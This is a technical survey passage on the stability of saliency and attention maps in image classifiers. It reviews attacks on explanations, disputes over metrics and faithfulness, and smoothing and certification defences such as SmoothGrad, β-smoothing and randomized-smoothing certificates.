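The attention weights in a low-entropy layer can change a lot, but they may still respond very little to a small change in the scores. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) analysed how strongly softmax weights respond to such changes in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. The response is largest, at 0.5 per unit of change, when two patches share all the weight equally. It falls to 1/N when N patches have equal weight, and approaches zero as a single patch takes all the weight.

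In the three-patch example, the response is 0.35 for the scores (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and 0.25 for (3, 1, 1), so the same small change in scores moves the more concentrated attention weights less. But if the scores grew because the query and key weights grew, the same change in the tokens changes the scores ten times as much, and the response relative to the tokens rises from 0.35 to 2.5. With another tenfold increase, to (30, 10, 10), it falls to almost zero.

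This last case isn't necessarily safe. The token change that would have swapped the first two scores at the start would still swap them, and the weights would now move by 1.41, the largest distance possible. But an attacker who follows the gradient could easily miss that token change, as on a ReLU network, so a measured movement near zero in the weights may come from a failed search.

Studies of attacks on predictions give mixed evidence on whether spreading attention helps. Yudin and colleagues trained a ViT-B with a penalty that pushes each row of attention weights toward being either even or fully concentrated. The penalty raised the model's CIFAR-100 accuracy under an attack with a budget of 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, found an advantage for spread-out attention in a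 Vision Transformer that locates abnormal regions in brain scans. Attacks did less damage on images where each token attended to more of the others, and adversarial training spread the attention further. Those images may have differed in other ways, though, and both studies measure the network's output rather than a saliency map.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) did measure the attention layers themselves. Differential attention computes two attention matrices and uses A₁ − λA₂, which removes what they have in common and sharpens the focus. If a small change to the image moves A₁ and A₂ equally far in the same direction, the subtraction cancels most of the movement, leaving 20% of it at λ = 0.8. If they move in opposite directions, the subtraction increases the movement to 180%. The paper found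 that opposite movement was common, and that attention layers with the subtraction were more sensitive to small random perturbations than standard ones, in both a Vision Transformer and CLIP. This mechanism differs from Proposition 2 because the extra sensitivity comes from the subtraction and not from low entropy, but it is another case in which a design that sharpens attention also makes it easier to disturb.

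### The price of stable attention

The most direct way to raise the entropy is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 10 turns (3, 1, 1) into (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that raising the temperature can make attention maps more stable but also leaves them diffuse and uninformative. Doing so after training changes the network and may reduce its accuracy. People usually want a map that picks out a few patches, but softmax attention that can produce such a map can, in principle, also pick out the wrong patches.

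A nearly even map also appears stable partly because of how stability is measured. Suppose an attack changes the weights of four patches from (0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247) to (0.247, 0.249, 0.251, 0.253). After scaling to length 1, the distance between the two maps is only 0.02, which would count as very stable in the table above. But the ranking has reversed, so the Spearman correlation is −1 and the top-2 intersection is zero. If the display software stretches the colours from the lowest weight to the highest, the user will see the brightest and darkest patches swap places.

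## When a map changes, is the map at fault or the network?

A saliency map can change under attack for two reasons. The network may process the altered image differently from the original, in which case a correct map has to change too. Or the network may process both images in much the same way, and the method that computes the map creates the difference. The cause determines whether the network or the map method needs replacing.

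### A correct report on an unstable network

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the map changes in their own experiments to the network. Altering the image really does change how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, so they argue that the map is still "doing what it is supposed to do".

In the two-pixel function with β = 100, for example, the two opposite gradients are both correct, and anyone could check them by changing the pixels slightly.

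I think this defence works for the gradient as a measurement but not for the gradient as an explanation.

A doctor choosing a biopsy site wants to know what made the scan look malignant, and the effect of an infinitesimal change in brightness is at best a proxy for that.

The defence is also harder to extend to other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT follow rules that their designers chose, so their results can't be checked against an independent quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every method of this kind rests on such choices, such as what to compare the image with. It cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An unstable network can't account for that disagreement, because the network and the input were the same.

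A third possibility is that the fault lies in what training leaves undecided. *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions* reports an argument by Anders and colleagues that the gradients of neural networks are underdetermined. Suppose two pixels are equal in every natural image. The functions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then agree on all the data, but their gradients are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Nothing in the data favors one of these functions over the others, so the gradient partly reflects accidents of training. Projecting each gradient onto the direction in which the data vary gives (1, 1) in all three cases. Anders and colleagues found that a projection of this kind made gradient-based maps more robust.

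### The same computation with a different map

A map attack changes the image, so it always leaves open whether the network's behaviour changed as well. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, removed this ambiguity by changing only how the image is encoded. They added a constant vector m to every image and changed the bias b of each first-layer neuron to b − w·m. The neuron then computes

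w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it computed before. Every later activation is therefore the same too, and so is every prediction. If the map changes, nothing inside the network can explain it.

For example, let S = 2x₁ + x₂ and take the image (1, 0), which scores 2. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives (0, −1), and a compensating bias of 3 keeps the score at 2. The gradient is (2, 1) in both versions, but gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), which moves all the credit from the first pixel to the second.

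Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a small fully connected network and a twin that takes the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones.

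The last of these failures occurs because zero stands for white in the second encoding, so a baseline of zero compares the digit with a white picture instead of a black one. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value as the baseline, the maps matched again. This fix failed when the added constant was a checkerboard pattern, because a single value can't match a shift that varies across the image. Shifting the baseline image along with the data would always work, since both x − x′ and the gradients along the path would stay the same. The fault therefore seems to lie less in the integration than in choosing a baseline without regard to the encoding.

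They also showed how someone could exploit this. To make gradient times input produce a chosen map T for one image, an attacker can set the shift m to T/∇S − x, dividing pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then T/∇S, and multiplying it by the gradient gives T. They used a hand-drawn cat as T and limited each pixel's shift to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. A cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. A person would also notice the cat in the shifted image, so this attack isn't hidden like the ones on the trailer truck.

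Which methods fail this test depends on the transformation chosen. Suppose a designer doubles the numbers that encode the red channel and halves the first-layer weights applied to them. The network's output stays the same, and so does gradient times input, but the gradient for the red channel halves. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only one kind of transformation.

Passing the test doesn't protect a method from map attacks either. The plain gradient passes but is easy to attack. Pattern attribution produced the same map under every shift that Kindermans and colleagues tried, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could make it produce a target map they chose. Some map methods are at fault for depending on the encoding, but that dependence can't be the general cause of fragility under attack.

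### Steering the class and the map separately

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, approached the question by attacking the prediction and the map together. Within a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for an image that minimises

L(x, c) + λ‖M(x) − T‖²

where L is small when the network predicts the attacker's class c, and T is the attacker's map. They ran the attack on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 ImageNet images for each network and four map methods. One was the plain gradient. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the last layer's feature maps by their contribution to the class. MASK searches for the pixels whose replacement with noise lowers the class probability most, and RTS trains a second network to predict the map directly.

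When T was the image's original map, the network predicted the attacker's class in at least 96% of cases, and the new map still overlapped well with the original. This is the reverse of a map attack. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the attack works because a map only partly describes the classifier, so an attacker can manipulate the two separately.

To test the conjecture, they picked a target class and a target map at random, where the map was a solid patch somewhere in the image. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in at least 99% of cases. The table shows how far the resulting maps were from the target and original maps, measured as the average absolute difference per pixel.

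| Distance of the new map from | Plain gradient | CAM | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen patch | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The original map | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

For CAM, MASK and RTS, the attacker clearly controlled the map. The plain gradient result is much weaker because most of the target is zero, so even a nearly blank map would be fairly close to it.

An attacker's ability to control the map and the class score separately doesn't show that the map is wrong. In CAM, the class score is approximately the sum of the map over all its grid cells. Contributions of (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) both add up to 4, so an attacker can move the evidence across the image without changing the score, and the map would correctly show that move. Separate control is therefore equally consistent with an unstable network and an incomplete map.

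A comparison across methods supports the conjecture better. Zhang and colleagues took images that fooled the classifier while keeping one method's map normal, then computed the other methods' maps for the same images. Images built to preserve the plain gradient map changed it by only 0.04 but changed the CAM map by 0.24, about as much as an ordinary prediction attack did (0.22). The network and the images were the same for both methods, so the CAM map must have reflected something that the plain gradient map did not.

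Integrated gradients provide at least a partial link between map and prediction. If the original image serves as the baseline for the altered one, completeness makes the scores add up to the change in the output, so a large change in the output requires large scores. But large scores can also occur when the output stays the same, because the scores then only have to sum to zero, as with +5 at one pixel and −5 at another.

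### Changes that are only in the measure

Some reported fragility may come from the metrics used to compare maps, rather than from the network or the map. If a saliency map is a fine checkerboard, with scores of 1 and 0 on alternating pixels, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The top-k intersection is then zero and the rank correlation is −1, the worst possible values, though a person would see the same grey texture.

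Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that penalizing small local shifts in this way makes maps look more fragile than they are. Their LENS measures count a top pixel as kept if one of the other map's top pixels lies within w pixels of it. On the checkerboard, this gives a perfect score even with w = 1.

They also propose computing the rank correlation after averaging each map over small windows, which helps less here. Averaging the checkerboard over 3 by 3 windows gives 5/9 where the score was 1 and 4/9 where it was 0. The difference between neighboring scores shrinks from 1 to 1/9, but the shift still reverses the ranking, so the correlation is still −1.

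On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues added random noise to images and compared the maps of a normally trained ResNet-50. The third column below uses w = 3. In the last column, the selected pixels must also be spread out.

| Map | Top-k intersection | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
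| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The higher scores should be compared with chance. With w = 3, each top pixel covers a window of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels lay at random on a 224 by 224 image, their windows would cover about 62% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.62. Spreading the pixels out raises that figure further. A score of 0.79 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, and the values in the last column may be close to chance. The original top-k intersection is too strict, but its chance level is only 2%, so a score of 0.38 is clear evidence of agreement.

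Local shifts explain much of the effect of random noise, but they can't explain a map whose highlighted region moves from a truck to a cloud, or from the lungs to the corner of an X-ray. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to target their own measure, the attack became weaker, even by that measure. They take this to mean that such attacks need a different approach.

Other researchers criticise different measures. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) objects that the usual distances between maps diverge from human perception. It instead measures the stability of the top-k features, a measure close to the one Kamath and colleagues criticise. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier work neglected normalisation, although software normalises maps before displaying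 them.

Kamath and colleagues tested what people see by showing participants flower photographs, each with its original map and a map from a perturbed copy, in random order. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with their measure and 30% with top-k intersection. They counted an answer as agreeing with top-k only if the participant preferred the original map. People who preferred the perturbed map, or who found the maps different but both relevant to the image, were counted as agreeing with their measure, so the 70% isn't the share of people who saw no difference.

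The survey also doesn't show whether an altered map would mislead anyone, because participants only judged the maps and didn't use them to make a decision. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study had a different task, which was to look for altered images. A direct test would give doctors the same scan with either the original map or an attacked one and compare where they chose to biopsy.

### Comparing images that the network scores alike

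Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, have another objection to the usual tests. Two images can look alike and receive the same label while the network gives them quite different scores. If their maps differ, the map method gets the blame for what may be the network's behaviour. They therefore call an image x̃ similar to x only if

|S(x) − S(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

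Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance ‖M(x) − M(x̃)‖₂ over such images, so lower is better. To find the images, they train a small generative network for each original to produce variants that look like it and keep its class. They consider random noise a poor substitute. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 did so 85% of the time.

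Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy) and chest X-rays. On each dataset, OSR ranked the map methods in the same order for both networks. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, did not. On CIFAR-10, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. They conclude that OSR separates the map method's weaknesses from the network's.

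The constant ranking is weaker evidence than it appears because OSR uses raw distances, which depend on the scale of the scores. Some methods produce larger scores than others, and if the order of methods by score size is the same for both networks, the ranking will be too. Repeating the comparison with normalised maps would show how much of the result remains without these differences in scale.

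The images may not be very similar in output, either. Kiourti and colleagues' examples use a δ of 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a change of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of the predicted class against any rival by about 148. The loss they print for the generative network also works against the definition, because it penalises score differences only when they are below δ. Requiring the image to keep its class and resemble the original reduces the problem but doesn't enforce δ.

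Even a perfect version of this measure would leave the dispute open. Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the outputs almost fixed and still replaced the maps. In the two-pixel example, the two images have equal scores, so they are similar by this definition. Under OSR, the large change in their maps would count against the gradient method, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues would count it against the network. A network can reach equal scores in different ways, so the definition settles the question of blame only by assuming an answer.

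### Stability against faithfulness

A saliency map that gives every pixel the same score for every image is perfectly stable under any attack but provides no information about the network. Stability is therefore useful only if the map is also faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which covers interpretability in general, argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones and that their insights should agree across methods. That may often be true, but two constant maps are also robust and agree completely, even though neither is faithful.

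Robustness and faithfulness can conflict. If a slight change to the image makes a network switch from relying on one pixel to relying on another, a faithful map has to switch too. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) proved that a map's robustness depends on the network's, so a robust network already has robust maps. For other networks, combining the network with a smoothing kernel makes the maps strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and supported it with experiments on six map methods and four networks.

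The two-pixel function with β = 100 illustrates the drawback of smoothing. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel gives about (0.56, 0.44) at (1.00, 0.98) and (0.44, 0.56) at (0.98, 1.00). The map now changes little between the two points, but it gives both pixels about equal weight, although the function depends mostly on one of them at each point.

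Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to put a number on this cost. They treat a smoothed map as the exact gradient of some other, smoother function, which they call a surrogate. The "explanation gap" is the squared distance between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the data. Since the surrogate is usually implicit, they estimate the gap from how fine-grained the maps are. They compute the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient map and of the other map, and take the difference. These are the estimated gaps, multiplied by 10,000:

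| Map | Small ReLU network | Same network with smooth activations | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

The small networks are convolutional and were trained on Imagenette, while the other two were pretrained on ImageNet. In the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad makes the map smoother but produces a large gap. With smooth activations, the plain gradient map is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network (0.202 against 0.286 on the same frequency scale), and its gap is zero by definition. This agrees with Tan and Tian's result that a better-behaved network avoids the trade-off. On the Vision Transformer, every method except Grad-CAM stays close to the plain gradient.

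The gap is measured against the plain gradient as the standard of faithfulness, so the zero gradient of a saturated function gets a perfect score, even though this is the failure that integrated gradients were meant to fix. The estimate also compares only how grainy the maps are, so a map that marks the wrong part of the image at the right level of detail would have no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure smoothness across the image, which isn't the same as stability, since a smooth blob can still move from the truck to the cloud under attack.

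Tests that remove pixels don't use the gradient as the standard. Kiourti and colleagues set random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlated the resulting drop in the class score with the sum of the map's scores for those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but did worst on this test. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but did better. This looks like the same trade-off, but the test favours maps that estimate each pixel's contribution, as integrated gradients and gradient times input do, over maps that estimate sensitivity.

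The choice of faithfulness measure can reverse the result. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, a procedure that uses statistical tests on noisy samples to filter unstable features out of a map. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional measures, but it raised scores significantly on the paper's own robust measures of faithfulness.

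## Can smoothing the explanation make it stable, and what can be guaranteed?

If smoother networks have more stable maps, an easy remedy is to smooth only the calculation of the map and leave the classifier unchanged. β-smoothing, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. With averaging, researchers can also prove a limit on how much a map can change, though so far only for very small changes to the image.

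### Computing the map on a smoother copy

Attackers also use softplus, but with a large β so that their copy closely approximates the ReLU network. The defence uses a small β because the curvature bound shrinks in proportion to β. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value around 1 works well. The defender's copy keeps the trained weights, and the original network still makes the prediction.

Smoothing can also erase information. In the two-pixel example, the map with β = 1 barely changed, but it gave both pixels almost equal scores, so it hardly showed which one set the output.

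Dombrowski and colleagues proved that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad are closely related in a network with a single ReLU neuron, g(x) = ReLU(w·x). If the noise η has the density

p(η) = β / (exp(βη/2) + exp(−βη/2))²

then the average of ∇g(x − η) over the noise equals the gradient of softplus(w·x) with parameter β/‖w‖. This density is a bell curve close to a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

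The proof is short for one input and w = 1. The slope of ReLU at x − η is 1 if η is below x and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that η is below x. For this density, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which equals the slope of softplus. At x = 0.5 with β = 1, for example, the noise switches the neuron off 38% of the time, so the average slope is 0.62.

With many inputs, only the noise along w affects the neuron, and the weights stretch it by a factor of ‖w‖. That is why the matching softplus has the parameter β/‖w‖. (The proof assumes that the noise along w has the same shape as the noise on a single pixel. For independent noise on each pixel, this is only approximately true.)

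The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks. Even within one layer, the same β corresponds to different amounts of noise for different neurons. Softplus with β = 1 matches noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 for a neuron with ‖w‖ = 1, but only 0.36 for one with ‖w‖ = 5. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on the observation that both methods produce visually similar maps, which are much less noisy than the plain gradient.

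In practice, β-smoothing takes less compute than SmoothGrad. It needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

β-smoothing also has less to offer when a network is already smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Of the networks it covers, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use a similar function called SiLU. SmoothGrad works with any activation function.

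### Attacks on the smoothed map

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested whether smoothing could undo an attack on the unsmoothed map. As they lowered β, the altered image's map stopped resembling the attacker's target and resembled the original map again. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. Smoothing is therefore useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but the test was fairly easy because the attacker had optimised the image for the unsmoothed map.

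They then attacked the smoothed maps directly, with β = 0.8 for β-smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. In 100 targeted attacks, either kind of smoothing made the plain gradient and relevance propagation maps match the target less closely. β-smoothing helped with all six of their map methods. The changes to the images were about as large as without smoothing, or slightly larger.

However, the attacks on β-smoothed maps were often weaker searches. For the plain gradient, the attack on the original map ran for 1,500 steps with a step size of 0.001, while the attack on the β-smoothed map ran for 500 steps with a step size of 0.00025. A smoother function may need fewer steps, but a longer search might have produced a stronger attack. The results for relevance propagation are more convincing because both attacks used the same settings. The SmoothGrad results are also more convincing because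 those attacks ran for 1,500 steps and used larger steps than the attacks on the original maps.

Wang and Kong (2024) found smaller gains in a later test, reported in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*. They averaged maps over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, then attacked the averaged maps of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the top-k intersection after the attack.

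| Training | Plain gradient | Plain gradient, smoothed | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Against prediction attacks (TRADES) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| For stable maps (IG-NORM) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| For stable maps (IGR) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Smoothing helped the ordinary network a little and slightly hurt two of the three specially trained ones. The small amount of noise may explain part of this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions allows a change of only about 2 brightness steps per value on average. More noise might protect the map better, but the map would then average over images less like the one the user wants explained.

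### Which function does the smoothed map describe?

The main objection to these methods is that the map explains a different function from the one that made the prediction. For β-smoothing, the two functions can differ greatly. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues put softplus into a trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy on Imagenette fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes.

If the copy can't tell a truck from a church, its gradients may not show how the original recognised the truck. Any such errors don't affect the classifier's accuracy, because nobody uses the copy to make predictions, but they are a reason to doubt the map.

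Low accuracy doesn't prove that the gradients are wrong, though. If someone adds 100 to one class's score for every image, the classifier always predicts that class. Its accuracy on ten equally common classes is then 10%, but the gradients of all the class scores are unchanged. Something similar may happen in the softplus copy. When a neuron's input is zero, ReLU outputs 0 and softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69. This extra output feeds into later layers and can shift the class scores a lot. But it also changes which later neurons are active, so the copy's gradients may not match the original's.

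Even if the smoothed network is highly accurate, its map may not explain the original network, because two functions can agree on all the data and still have different gradients. A better test is whether the smoothed map predicts how the original network behaves when, for example, someone removes the highest-scoring pixels. β-smoothing needs to pass this kind of test before its map counts as an explanation of the original network, even if the map resists attack.

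The objection is weaker for SmoothGrad, because every gradient in the average comes from the original network. SmoothGrad is also the exact gradient of a function that is easy to describe:

average of ∇S(x + η) = ∇(average of S(x + η))

The right-hand side is the gradient of the network's average class score over noisy copies of the image. A SmoothGrad map therefore accurately describes the original network's behaviour around the image, but not necessarily at the image itself. If the noise is strong enough, many of the gradients in the average come from copies that the network classifies differently from the original image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses the same smoothed score to extend its theory to ReLU networks.

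Tests of faithfulness give mixed results. SmoothGrad did worst in the pixel-removal test of Kiourti and colleagues, but Wang and Kong found that smoothing left localisation about the same for integrated gradients. On 5,000 ImageNet examples, their localisation score was 0.402 without smoothing, 0.409 with noise drawn from a ball and 0.411 with Gaussian noise. The loss of faithfulness from smoothing also seems to depend on the network. In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimated a much smaller explanation gap for SmoothGrad with smooth activations than with ReLU.

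Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, avoid the shifted activations by smoothing only the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation through a ReLU neuron with input z multiplies the gradient by 1 if z is positive and by 0 otherwise. They replace this factor with one that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. The forward pass keeps its ReLUs, so the activations and predictions don't change.

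Softened versions of four gradient-based methods did better than the originals in 46 of 60 comparisons. The tests used ResNet-50, VGG11 and a Pyramid Vision Transformer, with 1,000 ImageNet images and five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. None of the five measures is a targeted attack on the map, so it is unclear how much protection softening offers. A softened map also needn't be the gradient of any function. Softening avoids the objection that the map explains a different classifier, but the map then depends, as in relevance propagation, on a backward rule that the method's designers chose.

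### How averaging limits the change in a score

In all these tests, a stronger attack might have succeeded. A certificate removes that doubt by proving a limit that holds for every change to the input up to a given size. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derived one for averaged saliency maps from randomized smoothing, which other researchers had already used to certify class labels.

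Take any map method that gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and let mᵢ(x) be pixel i's average score when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the image. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. Then for every change δ,

|Φ⁻¹(mᵢ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(mᵢ(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ

This is because the noisy copies of the original and altered images form two overlapping clouds. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that no score can have very different averages over them.

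In the worst case, the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and 0 on the other. An average of 0.84 then means the original image lies one σ inside the boundary. Moving it 0.25σ toward the boundary leaves it 0.75σ inside, and the average falls to Φ(0.75) = 0.77. No other score with the same starting average can produce a larger drop. The argument applies to any network, including ReLU networks and Transformers.

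A saliency map is mostly useful for comparing pixels, and an attacker can lower one pixel's score while raising another's. Pixel i is therefore certain to stay above pixel j for every change of length up to ρ if

Φ⁻¹(mᵢ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(mⱼ(x)) ≥ 2ρ/σ

With ρ = 0.25σ, a pixel with an average score of 0.84 stays above every pixel with an average of 0.69 or less.

### From pairs of pixels to top-k intersection

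Levine and colleagues turn these comparisons into a lower bound on top-k intersection. If the pixel ranked i is certain to stay above the pixel ranked 2k − i, then at least i of the top k pixels remain in the top k.

For k = 4 and i = 3, the third-ranked pixel must be certain to stay above the fifth. Suppose an attack left fewer than three of the original top four pixels in the top four. Then at least two newcomers entered, and at least one of them originally ranked sixth or lower. But the original top three all stay above that newcomer, so they are also in the top four, which contradicts the assumption.

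In practice nobody can compute the exact averages, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 95% confidence, 50 noisy copies give each average a margin of error of 0.395, so the certificate can separate two scores only if they differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the margin falls to 0.031.

Even then, plain SmoothGrad had almost no certified overlap on ImageNet. Levine and colleagues had more success with **sparsified SmoothGrad**, which gives a score of 1 to the top fraction τ of values in each noisy copy's map and 0 to the rest. A value's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it reaches the top group, so a value that is consistently in that group averages close to 1, even if its gradient is much smaller than the image's largest. This widens the gaps between the averages.

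Sparsifying also gives a simple rule of thumb. Suppose a value is in the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies, so its average score is at least 0.5. In each copy, only 10% of the values score 1, so at most 20% can average 0.5 or more. With many samples and an attack much smaller than the noise, the value is therefore certain to stay in about the top 20%.

Levine and colleagues obtained useful certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet images, with k set to 20% of all values. But the radius was only 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this limit by changing 58 of the image's 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

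They tested larger changes by attacking a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using a slightly relaxed version of the method because the attack needs a gradient. This version resisted the attack significantly better than SmoothGrad. It did no better than Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients and had a certified overlap of practically zero on ImageNet, so a map without a certificate isn't necessarily fragile. They designed the attack on a separately trained softplus network, and one designed on the target network itself might have done more damage.

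### Certificates for individual pixels

A bound on top-k intersection gives a single number for the whole image and doesn't tell a doctor which of the marked pixels to trust. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. They turn the map of every noisy copy into a binary image, with 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest, and put each pixel into one of three groups:

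- **important**, if it is in the top K% in more than a share τ of the noisy copies
- **unimportant**, if it is outside the top K% in more than a share τ of them
- **undecided**, if neither holds with enough confidence.

Here τ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1, not the τ in sparsified SmoothGrad. The guarantee follows from the same limit on averages. If a pixel's share is above τ, no change to the input shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) can push that share below one half, so most noisy copies still give the same answer for that pixel. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The other radii tested were 0.17 and 0.22.

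A higher threshold would give a larger radius but requires more samples. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for all methods, because 100 copies are too few to certify any pixel at that threshold. Even if a pixel were in the top group in all 100, its true share could be bounded only above about 93% with 99.9% confidence, short of the required 95%.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 map methods on ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16:

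- Five pass scores backward: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.
- Five weight inner feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a mask across the image, and RISE uses random masks.

They computed each map both at the input pixels and at the last spatial layer, and left out relevance propagation and CAM for the Vision Transformer. Two of the convolutional networks had classified all 100 ImageNet images with high confidence, so less clear images might have fewer stable pixels.

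On ResNet-18, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at the input, followed by relevance propagation. The other backward methods had shares close to zero. Larger radii lowered the share for most methods. All methods did better at the last layer, where the maps are much coarser.

When K is small, the share of certified pixels can be misleading because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. For example, if a saliency method ranked the pixels at random for each noisy copy, then with K = 10% each pixel would fall outside the top group about 90% of the time. This is above the 75% threshold, so with enough samples every pixel would be certified as unimportant. For small K, the share of pixels certified as important is more informative.

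To check whether certified maps still locate the object, Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and measured the share of certified important pixels that fell in the correct quarter, which would be 25% by chance. Relevance propagation, RISE and occlusion came close to 100% at the input of ResNet-18 with K = 10%, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the last layer. On the Vision Transformer, RISE had the best balance between localisation and certified share, while the other methods failed on at least one.

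Some of the improvement at small K is automatic. If K is 50% and every top pixel is certified, at least half of those pixels must lie outside the correct quarter, which covers only 25% of the image. Methods with few certified pixels can also score well, because the score excludes undecided pixels. The plain gradient had the highest localisation score on ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.10, even though almost none of its pixels were certified.

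At the last layer, by contrast, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had very high certified shares on ResNet-18. Their maps were provably stable but nearly useless, because they were almost constant grid-like patterns that located the object no better than chance.

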